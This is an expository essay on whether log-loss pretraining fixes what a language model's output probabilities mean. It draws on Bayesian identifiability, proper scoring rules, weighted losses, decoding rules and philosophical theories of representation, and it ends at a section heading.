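# Does a known cross-entropy training objective fix what a pretrained model's outputs mean?

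## What is being asked about a model's outputs?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Its developers build it mainly by pretraining. They run the program over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually came next. This reduces the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A base model is a language model that has had this training and no later training with a different aim. Image classifiers commonly learn from the same loss, with labels such as "cat" in place of tokens.

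Anyone can write down the objective these systems were trained on, but it is less obvious what that objective implies about the meaning of the numbers they output.

The numbers owe their form to a last step called the softmax. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets it out, the network first computes one unrestricted score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

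$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The softmax guarantees only that its outputs are positive and add up to one, so they have the form of a probability distribution. This is true even if the scores come from an untrained network or one trained on a quite different objective. If the outputs are probabilities *of* something, the reason must lie outside the softmax, and the obvious candidate is the training.

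Suppose a prompt reads "I tossed the coin and it landed on", and the model assigns 0.7 to "heads". This number could be a belief that the coin is bent and lands heads seven times in ten. It would then be an event probability, the probability that something happens in the world. It could also be a forecast that seven in ten passages that begin this way continue with "heads", which might be true even of fair coins if people like writing "heads" more. Or it could be a choice, an output that does well under some system of rewards.

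Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to distinguish these readings. If the aim is to guess correctly as often as possible, and the coin favours heads, the best policy is to answer "heads" every time, so the model's probability for "heads" should be 1, not 0.7. A probability of 0.7 could still be a choice if training penalised missing heads more than missing tails, but it would then combine a belief about the coin with the penalties for being wrong about it. Wagner and Abend also cite a finding that models favour heads even when the prompt says the coin is fair. This fits a forecast about text better than a belief about the coin, although it doesn't prove that the output is a forecast.

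### Beliefs, costs and choices

Bayesian decision theory provides the usual tools for distinguishing such readings. It explains an output by what an observer believed and what they stood to lose.

A box holds a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Somebody draws one, tosses it once and gets tails. Ana has to say which coin it was. Her *prior* is the probability she gave to each coin before the toss, say 0.8 for the bent coin and 0.2 for the fair one. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence, here tails, with each coin, which is 0.25 for the bent coin and 0.5 for the fair one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 for the bent coin and 0.1 for the fair one. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the *posterior*, her probabilities after the toss, which are two thirds for the bent coin and one third for the fair one.

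She can now use her posterior in two ways. She can state a *predictive distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible next outcome given what she has seen. The probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 2/3. Or she can make a *decision*, which is an output she picks because it does well under some loss or reward. For that she needs a *loss function*, which assigns a loss to each output for each way the world might be. If naming the wrong coin has a loss of 1 whichever coin it was, she should name the bent coin.

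Two more terms apply when someone studies Ana, or a network, from outside. Probabilities are *calibrated* when they match frequencies, so that a token given a probability of 0.7 follows in about 70% of such cases. A quantity is *identified* when the observations and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. An outsider observes that Ana chose the bent coin and would like to identify her prior, her likelihood and her loss function.

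### Many explanations for one choice

Ben also names the bent coin, which is a problem for the outsider. Ben's prior is 0.5 for each coin, but his penalty is 1.6 for failing to name the bent coin when the coin was bent and 0.4 for failing to name the fair coin when it was fair.

| | Weight on the bent coin | Weight on the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: prior × likelihood × cost of a miss | 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 |
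| Ben: prior × likelihood × cost of a miss | 0.5 × 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 |

Their weights agree, so they make the same choice, but their beliefs differ. Ben's posterior for the bent coin is one third, and he names it because missing it would be four times as bad for him as the opposite mistake. Heads would not have exposed the difference either, because the weights would then have been 0.6 and 0.1 for both of them.

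Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, state the general version for experiments on human perception. A stimulus *s*, such as the length of a time interval, produces a noisy measurement *x* in the senses, and the observer reports the estimate with the lowest expected loss:

$$s^*(x) = \arg\min_{\hat{s}} \int q(x \mid s)\, q(s)\, L(s, \hat{s})\, ds$$

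The prior, likelihood and loss enter this formula only as a product. We can therefore multiply them by any three functions of the state, φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and φ₃(s) respectively, without changing the best estimate, as long as the product of the three functions is the same positive constant for every *s*. For a given measurement, this multiplies the expected loss of every candidate estimate by that constant. For example, Ben's prior is Ana's multiplied by φ₁, which is 0.625 for the bent coin and 2.5 for the fair one. His loss is hers multiplied by φ₃, which is 1.6 for the bent coin and 0.4 for the fair one. Their likelihoods are the same, so φ₂ is 1 for both coins.

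An exchange between prior and loss that leaves the likelihood unchanged, as with Ana and Ben, works for every measurement. The qualifier "for a given measurement" is needed because an exchange that alters the likelihood can fit one measurement and fail at the next. This leaves some room for experiments to tell the explanations apart. The later *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* disputes how pessimistic one should be about distinguishing explanations of human behaviour.

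The same difficulty arises when researchers infer people's beliefs from their responses. In *Observing the Observer (I)*, Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) connect it to the complete class theorem of statistics. Under this theorem, every admissible decision rule is optimal for some pairing of beliefs and loss function. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Daunizeau and colleagues add that the pairing is never unique. So a researcher who finds beliefs and a loss function that together rationalise a subject's behaviour has learned very little about the subject's actual beliefs or loss function, because some such pair was bound to exist.

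Economists face a closely related problem, called state-dependent utility. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) describes a person who is indifferent between two bets: prize *x* if some event happens and prize *y* if not, or the same prizes the other way round. The natural inference is that the person gives the event a probability of 1/2, but 1/3 fits equally well if every prize is worth twice as much to the person when the event happens, as it might be if the event changed an exchange rate. Choices identify only the combination of probability and utility, and infinitely many pairs of the two give the same combination. Baccelli thinks the literature has overstated how widely the problem applies, because models of choice that depart from expected utility are less exposed to it, but he does not dispute the problem within expected utility.

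Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had language models decide whether a patient has a disease, and wanted to infer how the models weighed missed cases against false alarms. A model that diagnoses the disease might give it a probability of 0.6 and treat both errors as equally bad, or give it a probability of 0.2 and treat a missed case as five times worse than a false alarm. The decision alone doesn't show which. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for its probability in a separate prompt and used the answer as a stand-in for its belief. They could then infer the weighting, provided that the model used the same probability in its decision. Their results held up when they varied how they asked, which is some reassurance.

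Researchers usually solve this problem by adding an assumption of this kind. Acerbi and colleagues list the constraints that perception researchers use: a theory of sensory noise that fixes the likelihood, extra measurements from separate experiments, or the assumption that people adopt whatever loss function the task's reward system imposes. The last assumption is doubtful for human volunteers, who may care more about avoiding embarrassing errors than about a small payment, and the data may not be enough to correct it. When Acerbi and colleagues simulated an experiment on judging time intervals, with 500 trials in each of two conditions, the responses only weakly constrained the width of the observer's loss function.

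### The argument from the training loss

For a pretrained network the same assumption looks far stronger. Log loss was not an incentive that somebody offered to an agent with interests of its own. It was the function whose slope determined every adjustment of the parameters. Hence the thought that here, unusually, one of the three unknowns can simply be looked up. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The loss function that training minimised is on record: it was log loss on the next token (or on the label, for a classifier).
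2. The expected log loss is lowest when the output is a truthful predictive distribution.
3. The trained network is near that optimum.
4. So the network's output reports a prediction and is not a decision, and the loss function is no longer unknown.

The argument needs more than the fact that the network outputs probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben each report the probability that the coin is the bent one, instead of naming a coin. Under plain log loss the best report is the posterior, so Ana says 2/3 and Ben says 1/3, and their reports show that their posteriors differ. But if Ben's loss is a weighted log loss that multiplies the penalty by 1.6 when the coin was the bent one and by 0.4 when it was the fair one, his best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 2/3, the same as Ana's. A reported probability, like a choice of coin, can therefore depend on the weights in the loss without revealing them.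 The argument needs the actual loss to be unweighted, and it needs the network to have responded to that loss in the way the mathematics prescribes.

Premise 1 is safe for a base model whose developers have described its training. It becomes complicated once they train the model further, for instance to maximise a reward that reflects human ratings, because several objectives have then shaped the same parameters. This premise is at issue when we ask what outputs mean after such fine-tuning, or what measurements show before and after it.

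Premise 2 rests on the theorem that log loss is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the reported distribution equals the believed one. A further proof is needed to show why this makes the output of training a predictive distribution. Because the training data are texts, the premise also raises the question of whether the probabilities are about texts or about the world that the texts describe. This question is separate from whether the probabilities are accurate.

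Premise 3 is empirical, because the theorem describes an optimum and training produces a particular network that may not be close to it. Aboulalaâ points out that the true distribution of text generally lies outside the family of distributions the network can represent, so even ideal training would produce only the nearest member of that family. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), however, reports strong theoretical and experimental evidence that base models are typically calibrated on the next token. This is encouraging, but calibration is a weaker property than nearness to the optimum. A model that gave "heads" 0.7 after every mention of a coin toss, ignoring everything else in the text, would be calibrated on those tosses if "heads" followed 70% of them, but it would be a poor predictor. Other kinds of evidence are therefore needed to establish whether the training objective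 describes what the trained network does.

Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion identifies only the loss and leaves the prior and the likelihood unknown. Ana's products of 0.2 and 0.1 could also have come from an even prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2, with no change in the loss. How much the conclusion is worth depends on why the prior and the likelihood stay unidentified once the loss is known, and on what observations could separate them.

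The phrase "the loss function" is also ambiguous. It can mean the loss behind a model's probabilities, or how bad each error is for someone who acts on them. The probabilities usually go on to a further step that picks a token, and Wagner and Abend call the rule for that step a decision function. One such rule is to always take the most probable option, which is optimal for someone who counts every error as equally bad. A hospital that acts on a classifier's output will count some errors as worse than others. The record of training could establish the loss behind the probabilities, but not how a user weighs errors.

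### Three senses of "mean"

"What does the 0.7 mean?" can be any of three questions, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

The least demanding question is **what the number estimates**, meaning which quantity in the world or in the data it tracks, and how well. A number can estimate something even if the system that produces it has no beliefs, as a thermometer reading estimates temperature. Aboulalaâ says that an output of 0.7 is an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition. The argument from the training loss is primarily about meaning in this sense.

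Another question is **what the network computes** to produce its output. Perception researchers have argued for years over the same question about people. Acerbi and colleagues distinguish Bayesian theory as a benchmark of ideal performance from Bayesian theory as a process model, in which the brain represents priors, likelihoods and losses separately and reuses them across tasks. Two networks could both answer 2/3 for the bent coin after tails. One might multiply a stored prior by a likelihood, while the other might have learned to output 2/3 whenever that pattern appears. Their outputs on this task would be identical, so we can't determine from the optimum of the loss which network training has produced.

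In the most demanding sense, asking what a model's outputs mean is asking **what the network believes**, if it believes anything. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's beliefs as a single probability measure over possible states of the world, so its credences on logically related questions must be consistent. It distinguishes these credences from the observable distribution over generated responses. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) infers one hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interprets it as a degree of belief, and tests whether it predicts how the model responds to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicts the responses well enough that Smolin finds it useful to describe those models as holding beliefs.

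A belief in Smolin's sense shows up as a pattern across many prompts, whereas the 0.7 is the output after one prompt. The 0.7 can differ from the model's belief without any malfunction. A model might accept bets on the coin at even odds, answer "one half" when asked for the chance of heads, and still give "heads" 0.7 after "it landed on", because people tend to write "heads" there.

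## Why does training under log loss make the output a predictive distribution?

The second premise is that a truthful predictive distribution has the lowest expected log loss. The proof is short and shows exactly which quantity the output must equal.

### The derivation

Take one context, "I tossed the coin and it landed on". Let $q(v)$ be the probability that token $v$ comes next in texts like those in the training data, and let $p(v)$ be the probability that the network gives to $v$. When $v$ does come next, the loss is $-\log p(v)$. The expected loss is therefore

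$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v) + \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of $q$, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. It depends only on the texts, not on the model's parameters, so training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$.

The divergence is never negative. To see this, use the fact that $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t = p(v)/q(v)$ and summing over the tokens that sometimes come next gives

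$$\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \le \sum_v \big(p(v)-q(v)\big) \le 0$$

The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only if $p(v)=q(v)$ for every token $v$. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the output equals the true conditional distribution.

Suppose "heads" follows this context 70% of the time and "tails" 30%. With natural logarithms, three possible outputs compare as follows.

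| Output for "heads" | Loss if "heads" follows | Loss if "tails" follows | Expected loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

An output of 0.99 has a lower loss than 0.7 in seven cases out of ten, but its loss in the other three cases is so large that it has the worst average of the three outputs. The last column is the divergence. Even the best output, 0.7, has an expected loss of 0.611, because nobody can predict these continuations perfectly.

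Training averages the loss over many contexts, and the same result holds for that average. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the general theorem. Under a strictly proper loss, the average is lowest only if the output equals the conditional distribution in every context, except those with probability zero, where the theorem doesn't constrain the output. Only strictly proper losses have this property for every possible data distribution.

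The probability a language model gives a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities for that text. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a network with the correct distribution at every token therefore has the correct distribution over whole texts.

The theorem is about the distribution the training texts were sampled from, not the relative frequencies of continuations in the sample. Most long passages occur only once in a training set, so the token that follows such a passage has a relative frequency of 1, and a network that reproduced these frequencies would have memorised the text.

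It also matters whether $q$ is a belief or a frequency. Strictly proper losses first came from weather forecasting, where Brier proposed one in 1950 so that forecasters could not gain by misreporting their beliefs. In that setting, $q$ is the forecaster's belief, and she minimises the loss she expects. In training, $q$ is a frequency in the data, and an optimisation procedure minimises the loss. The algebra is the same, but in training it supports only a claim about what the output estimates, not about what the network believes.

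### The early proofs for classifiers

The claim that a network's outputs estimate probabilities is older than large language models. Richard and Lippmann (1991) complained in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* that engineers often treated outputs as yes-or-no values and took anything not near 0 or 1 as a sign that the network needed more training. But an output of 0.6 may mean that 60% of such inputs belong to the class.

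They gave short proofs for two losses. For squared error, let the target $d$ be 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The expected squared error for a given input then splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(p-d)^2\big] = \big(p-E[d]\big)^2 + \mathrm{var}(d)$$

The network can't affect the variance, so the best output is the mean of $d$, and the mean of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Richard and Lippmann's proof for cross-entropy is similar and treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The version now standard in language models is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which their paper calls the "normalized-likelihood" cost function. They credited Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook with the two-class result for squared error, and a 1990 paper by Hampshire and Pearlmutter with the one for cross-entropy.

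They also listed the assumptions behind the proofs: enough training data, a network complex enough to represent the probabilities, and classes that appear in the training data in the right proportions. In simulations where they knew the true probabilities, a network with 24 hidden units and 4,000 training examples per class estimated them closely, except where examples were rare. Cutting the network to 4 hidden units or the data to 1,000 examples per class made the estimates worse.

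Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, asked which losses have this property at all. They imagined 100 patients with the same symptom, of whom 90 have a disease, and asked when a network trained on these records would output 0.9. For differentiable losses, their answer amounts to a condition on the slope. With $y$ equal to 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others, the loss must satisfy

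$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = w(p)\,(p-y), \qquad w(p)>0$$

Averaging over patients replaces $y$ with its mean $q$, which here is 0.9. The average slope is then $w(p)(p-q)$. This is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at $q$ whatever the function $w$ is. For squared error, $w$ is the constant 2, and for cross-entropy it is $1/(p(1-p))$. If the error is raised to the fourth power instead of squared, the slope no longer has this form, and the best output for the same patients is about 0.68.

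### Losses with a different optimum

The fourth-power loss is an unusual choice, but several common losses also have an optimum other than the conditional distribution.

Zero-one loss counts an error whenever the option given the highest probability does not occur. For the 0.7 coin, every output above 0.5 for "heads" has the same expected loss of 0.3, so this loss determines only which side is more probable. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, classify it as proper but not strictly proper, because the true distribution is a best report but others score equally well in expectation. They also warn against the linear score, which is the probability given to what occurred. For this coin, a network maximises its expected linear score by giving "heads" a probability of 1. Anyone who read that output as a predictive distribution would wrongly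 conclude that "tails" never occurs.

If the target is a real number, the best output under squared error is the mean, which doesn't determine the rest of the distribution. Suppose a bus arrives after 2 minutes with probability 0.7 and after 12 minutes with probability 0.3. The best output is 5 minutes, although the bus never arrives then, and it would also be 5 for a bus that always took 5 minutes. Under absolute error, the best output is the median, 2 minutes. The earlier result for squared error was different only because the target was 0 or 1, so its mean was the probability of a 1.

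In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows that an error measure can badly mislead when it doesn't match the quantity being forecast. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true conditional mean. Another reported 0.05 every day. The second had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error is the wrong measure for forecasts of the mean.

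Classifiers for rare diseases often use a weighted cross-entropy, which multiplies the loss on positive cases by a weight $b$ and the loss on negative cases by $1-b$. If the probability of the disease given the image is $q$, the slope condition gives the best output $a$ directly:

$$b\,q\,w(a)(a-1) + (1-b)(1-q)\,w(a)\,a = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a = \frac{bq}{bq+(1-b)(1-q)}$$

The function $w$ cancels, so the formula holds for any weighted loss built on a differentiable, strictly proper one. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) derive the formula in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* and apply it to detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Fewer than 2% of their images were labeled as pneumonia, and an earlier system for the same task had used a weight of about 0.99. With $b=0.99$, an image with a 1% probability of pneumonia should get an output of 0.5. An output of 0.9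 corresponds to a probability of about 8%, and an output of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of 50%. A doctor who read these outputs as probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk.

The same output of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a probability of 1/2 under plain log loss but 1/100 under this weighted version. In the same way, Ben reported 2/3 for the bent coin while believing 1/3.

### Undoing a known distortion

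Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the formula and recover the probability:

$$q = \frac{(1-b)\,a}{b+(1-2b)\,a}$$

This works if the outputs are loss-calibrated, meaning that no relabelling, such as replacing every 0.5 with 0.4, would lower the training loss. Whether trained networks meet this condition is an empirical question, which Caplin and colleagues tested with several different weights.

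Some other common modifications are reversible too. Label smoothing mixes the target distribution with a uniform one to discourage overconfidence. With $m$ options and a smoothing factor $\varepsilon$, Shao and colleagues give the optimum as $(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon/m$. With two options and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the 0.7 coin should get 0.68. Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability given to the correct class grows, so training concentrates on hard examples. Its optimum differs from the class probability, but *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) derives a transformation that recovers the class probability from it.

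So we can recover probabilities from the best outputs under a loss that isn't strictly proper, as long as different probabilities lead to different best outputs and we know the rule connecting them. Zero-one loss doesn't meet the first condition, because a 51% chance and a 99% chance can lead to the same best output. Squared error on waiting times doesn't meet it either, because the best output is the mean, and many distributions share a mean.

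The composition of the training data matters as much as the weights in the loss. If a data set has one positive case for every ten negatives, repeating each positive ten times moves the optimum exactly as far as a weight of 10/11 would. Someone who knew that the loss was plain log loss, but not that the positives were repeated, would misread every output. Richard and Lippmann correct a classifier's outputs by dividing each one by that class's share of the training data, multiplying by its share in actual use, and rescaling. The same issue arises in language models when developers repeat some texts. The $q$ in the derivation is then the frequency in the training mixture, not in everything people have written.

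### Why it doesn't matter which strictly proper loss it was

Log loss is one of many strictly proper losses. Others include the Brier score, which is squared error on 0/1 targets, and the spherical score, which divides the probability assigned to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery prove that any bounded, strictly convex function on the set of distributions generates a strictly proper loss. All these losses have the same optimum, so an outsider who saw only the outputs of an ideally trained network couldn't tell which loss its developers had used.

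The argument from the training loss still holds, because it takes the loss from the training record and doesn't infer it from the outputs. The outputs alone can't identify the loss, just as with Ana and Ben, since they are compatible with infinitely many losses. But the ambiguity among strictly proper losses is harmless, because an optimal output of 0.7 means the same thing under all of them, whereas with Ana and Ben a different loss meant a different belief.

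An ideally trained network's output is a predictive distribution even though it is also, formally, a decision. Decision theory allows acts to be distributions, and of all the distributions the network could output, it gives the one with the lowest expected log loss. That distribution is $q$ itself, so the output reports $q$ accurately, without distortion from the loss. Under the weighted loss, by contrast, the best output for a 1% risk was 0.5, which reflects the loss's weights as well as the risk.

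The choice among strictly proper losses matters for a network that falls short of the optimum. For the 0.7 coin, an output of 0.99 is slightly better than 0.4 by the Brier score, with an excess loss of 0.084 against 0.090, but much worse by log loss, with an excess of 0.778 against 0.184. Miller and colleagues proved that a model too simple to represent the true probabilities will come as close to them as it can, as measured by the training loss. Training under log loss therefore penalizes a network especially heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens.

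Log loss became the standard for text because it is the only strictly proper loss, up to rescaling and added constants, that depends solely on the probability given to the text that occurred. The others need the whole distribution, and there are far too many possible texts to sum over. Shao and colleagues avoided this by applying the Brier and spherical scores one token at a time, so that each sum covers only the vocabulary. They used these scores to train translation and summarisation systems and to fine-tune LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. They report that changing the loss alone could substantially improve the generated text. Strictly proper losses share the same optimum, so the change would have made no difference if every network had reached it.

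### Where decisions come in

Turning the distribution into a diagnosis or a next word requires a separate decision rule, as Richard and Lippmann already recognised for classifiers. They gave the example of a machine that reads the amounts on cheques. Misreading an amount may cost more than having a person check it, so the machine should reject any cheque whose most probable reading falls below a set probability threshold. The bank can change this threshold without retraining the network.

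Language models have decoding rules instead. Argmax decoding always takes the most probable token. For the 0.7 coin, this matches the actual continuation 70% of the time, whereas sampling a token from the distribution would match it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

However, choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text. Suppose word A has probability 0.6 and ten equally probable continuations, while word B has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. Argmax starts with A and ends with a text of probability 0.06, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.4. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at each step. Whoever runs the model has to decide whether to aim for the most probable token at each step or the most probable text overall.

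Temperature is another setting of this kind. The program divides the network's scores by a number $T$ before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T=1$ the coin's 0.7 stays the same. At $T=0.5$ it becomes about 0.84, at $T=2$ about 0.60, and as $T$ approaches zero the rule turns into argmax. A user who repeats the prompt many times at $T=1$ sees "heads" in about 70% of the replies and can estimate the model's probability from them. Under argmax the user sees "heads" every time and can't tell a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.99.

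## Does the training objective describe what the trained network does?

The proof in the previous section is about a network with the lowest possible expected log loss. So the argument from the training loss also needs its third premise, that real training produces a network close to that minimum.

### A standard or a description

"The model was trained to predict the next token" can be read as setting a standard, under which an output is right if it matches the distribution of continuations and wrong otherwise. It can also be read as a claim that the network's outputs do roughly match that distribution.

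Suppose "heads" follows the coin prompt 70% of the time and the network assigns it a probability of 0.99. If the objective is meant to describe what the network does, the description is false for this prompt. If it is a standard, the output is a bad forecast, and we can use the objective to identify what is being forecast and measure how bad the forecast is. Similarly, a marking scheme for a spelling test fixes which answers are correct but doesn't show that the pupils can spell.

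Some writers on AI safety hold that we know fairly exactly what a base model optimises for, namely next-token prediction, but that a model fine-tuned on human ratings optimises for something opaque. Others reply that we know exactly what developers optimised each model for: log loss for the base model and an estimate of reward for the fine-tuned one. On this view, we don't know what, if anything, either network is itself optimising.

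The reply is right about the logic. If we can't tell how a fine-tuned model works from its training record, we can't tell how a base model works from its record either. The first group can still point out that pretraining uses vast amounts of text and fine-tuning relatively little data, so a base model has probably come closer to its objective. That may well be true, but the argument now rests on the amount of training rather than on the objective being on record.

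The third premise, though, requires only that the network's outputs be close to the right ones, not that the network be optimising anything. A printed table with the correct frequency of every continuation has no goals, but it would have the lowest possible log loss.

### Can training history fix the standard?

Teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories, supports reading the objective as a standard. These theories explain what a representation is about by its function, and usually explain that function by its history. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the stock example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because of what hearts did in evolutionary history. A stopped heart still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, an animal's alarm state can have the function of tracking predators and still occur when no predator is near. *The Vector Grounding Problem*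 (2023) explains that such functions make sense of misrepresentation as well as accurate representation.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to language models by treating training as artificial selection. On this account, a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. The 0.7 would then be a forecast because the parameters that produce it were selected for making good forecasts.

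Training may not be a form of selection, since natural selection works on a population of competing variants, whereas training adjusts a single network step by step. *The Vector Grounding Problem* leaves this open but notes that learning may be enough without selection, according to a theory that the philosopher Nicholas Shea published in 2018. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, for Shea, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition behind it. This can happen through natural selection or through learning from feedback. Pretraining seems to qualify, since each adjustment of the parameters reinforces whatever raised the probability of the token that came next.

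The main objection is that a system's history doesn't determine what its states represent. When a frog snaps at a fly, its visual state might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. These nearly always came together in the frog's ancestry, so selection favoured tracking all of them. A language model's history is also ambiguous. Training reinforced whatever made "heads" probable in the right passages, which could be a state that tracks how people write about coins or one that tracks how coins land, as far as people report it accurately. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) requires a function that involves the world, with a mapping from internal states to external ones, and has difficulty finding one in pretraining, where the task is usually just to predict missing words. Training history therefore gives more support to a standard based on how people write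 about coins than to one based on how coins land.

*Making AI Intelligible* also describes the objection that, on the theory, a creature with no history of selection would have no functions and so no content, however intelligently it behaved. The parallel for networks is one whose parameters were set at random and happened to equal those of a trained model. Its outputs would match the frequencies equally well, but on the theory, they would not be forecasts. How much this matters depends on the sense of "mean". If the question is only which quantity the number tracks, the match is enough, whatever the network's history.

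Even if teleosemantics is correct, it can't establish the third premise. Under the theory, errors are failures to perform a function, so a network could have the function of predicting text and still predict it badly on any number of prompts.

### From token probabilities to beliefs

A more ambitious claim is that the network's outputs reveal its degrees of belief, or credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean literally that the model has internal states that play the same causal role as human confidence. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that such states exist but find the evidence inconclusive. For example, researchers have trained probes, small separate networks that read a model's internal activations, to predict better than chance whether a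 statement is true. The activations therefore carry information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if it were reading something like desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and its success doesn't show that the model attaches a degree of confidence to each proposition.

Knowing how a model was trained does help in deciding which answer frequencies could indicate its credences, since those frequencies depend on the temperature the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary temperature is the one used in training, typically 1, because training corrected the model's estimates at that setting. For the same reason, they recommend sampling from the full distribution, not only from its most probable tokens.

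A researcher then knows which numbers to read, but these are probabilities of tokens, whereas credences are about propositions. Suppose a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and it gives 0.55 to "Yes", 0.05 to "Absolutely", 0.20 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words. Its credence could be 0.55 if we count only "Yes", 0.60 if we add "Absolutely", or 0.75 if we divide that 0.60 by the total for clear answers either way. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The first ignores synonyms of "Yes", and the second doesn't explain what to do with the probability on irrelevant words. The third discards "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% probability of that word with the rest. Rewording the question can also change all these numbers.

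Better training would not remove these difficulties. A network that matched the distribution of text perfectly would still spread its probability over synonyms and hedges, because people use them. So the third premise could be true and we still wouldn't know what the network believes.

### Why training can miss the optimum

Write $\mathcal{L}(p)$ for the expected log loss of a network with outputs $p$. Three other distributions help to locate its errors: the true distribution $q$, the best distribution $p_F$ that the network's architecture can represent, and the distribution $p_N$ that has the lowest loss on the actual training sample. The trained network's excess loss is then

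$$\mathcal{L}(p)-\mathcal{L}(q) = \big[\mathcal{L}(p_F)-\mathcal{L}(q)\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}(p_N)-\mathcal{L}(p_F)\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}(p)-\mathcal{L}(p_N)\big]$$

The bracketed terms are the effects of limited capacity, finite data and imperfect optimisation. The last can be negative because a network that fits its sample perfectly may have memorised chance patterns in it, and stopping training early can then bring the outputs closer to $q$.

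Descriptions of training often omit these gaps. Keeling and Street write that training continues until the model's estimates closely approximate the true distribution of tokens in the training data. In practice, developers stop when the computing budget runs out or the loss on held-out text stops improving, and neither is a sign that the estimates are accurate.

The loss alone isn't enough to determine how far a network is from the optimum, because it includes the entropy of text, which nobody knows. If a network gives "heads" a probability of 0.5 and its average loss is 0.693, the coin prompts might be evenly split between "heads" and "tails", which would make the forecast perfect. They might also be split 70 to 30, since an output of 0.5 has the same loss either way. Comparing the output with the frequency of "heads" would reveal the error in this case, but no such comparison is possible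 for a long passage that occurs only once.

The stated loss may also be only part of what training minimises. Developers often add a penalty on large parameters. According to research that *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) draws on, training favours some solutions even without an explicit penalty, as if the loss contained an extra term for complexity that isn't listed in any training record.

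Another problem is that the average loss constrains a network's outputs on rare prompts very weakly. If the average excess loss is $\varepsilon$ and a group of contexts makes up a share $\pi$ of the training distribution, the average excess within the group can be as high as $\varepsilon/\pi$. For example, giving "heads" a probability of 0.99 when the right probability is 0.7 produces an excess of 0.778. A network with an average excess of 0.01, which would be an excellent result, could make this mistake on every prompt in a group with a 1% share, because doing so would add less than 0.008 to the average. If the group's share were one in a million, the mistake would have almost no effect on the average.

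The training objective does not constrain the model's output for a prompt that never occurs in the training distribution. The output then depends on how the network generalises from other prompts. It is also unclear what would count as a correct output, since there is no frequency of continuations for it to match. This affects any experiment that uses strange prompts to find out what a model thinks.

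### A guarantee that doesn't need the optimum

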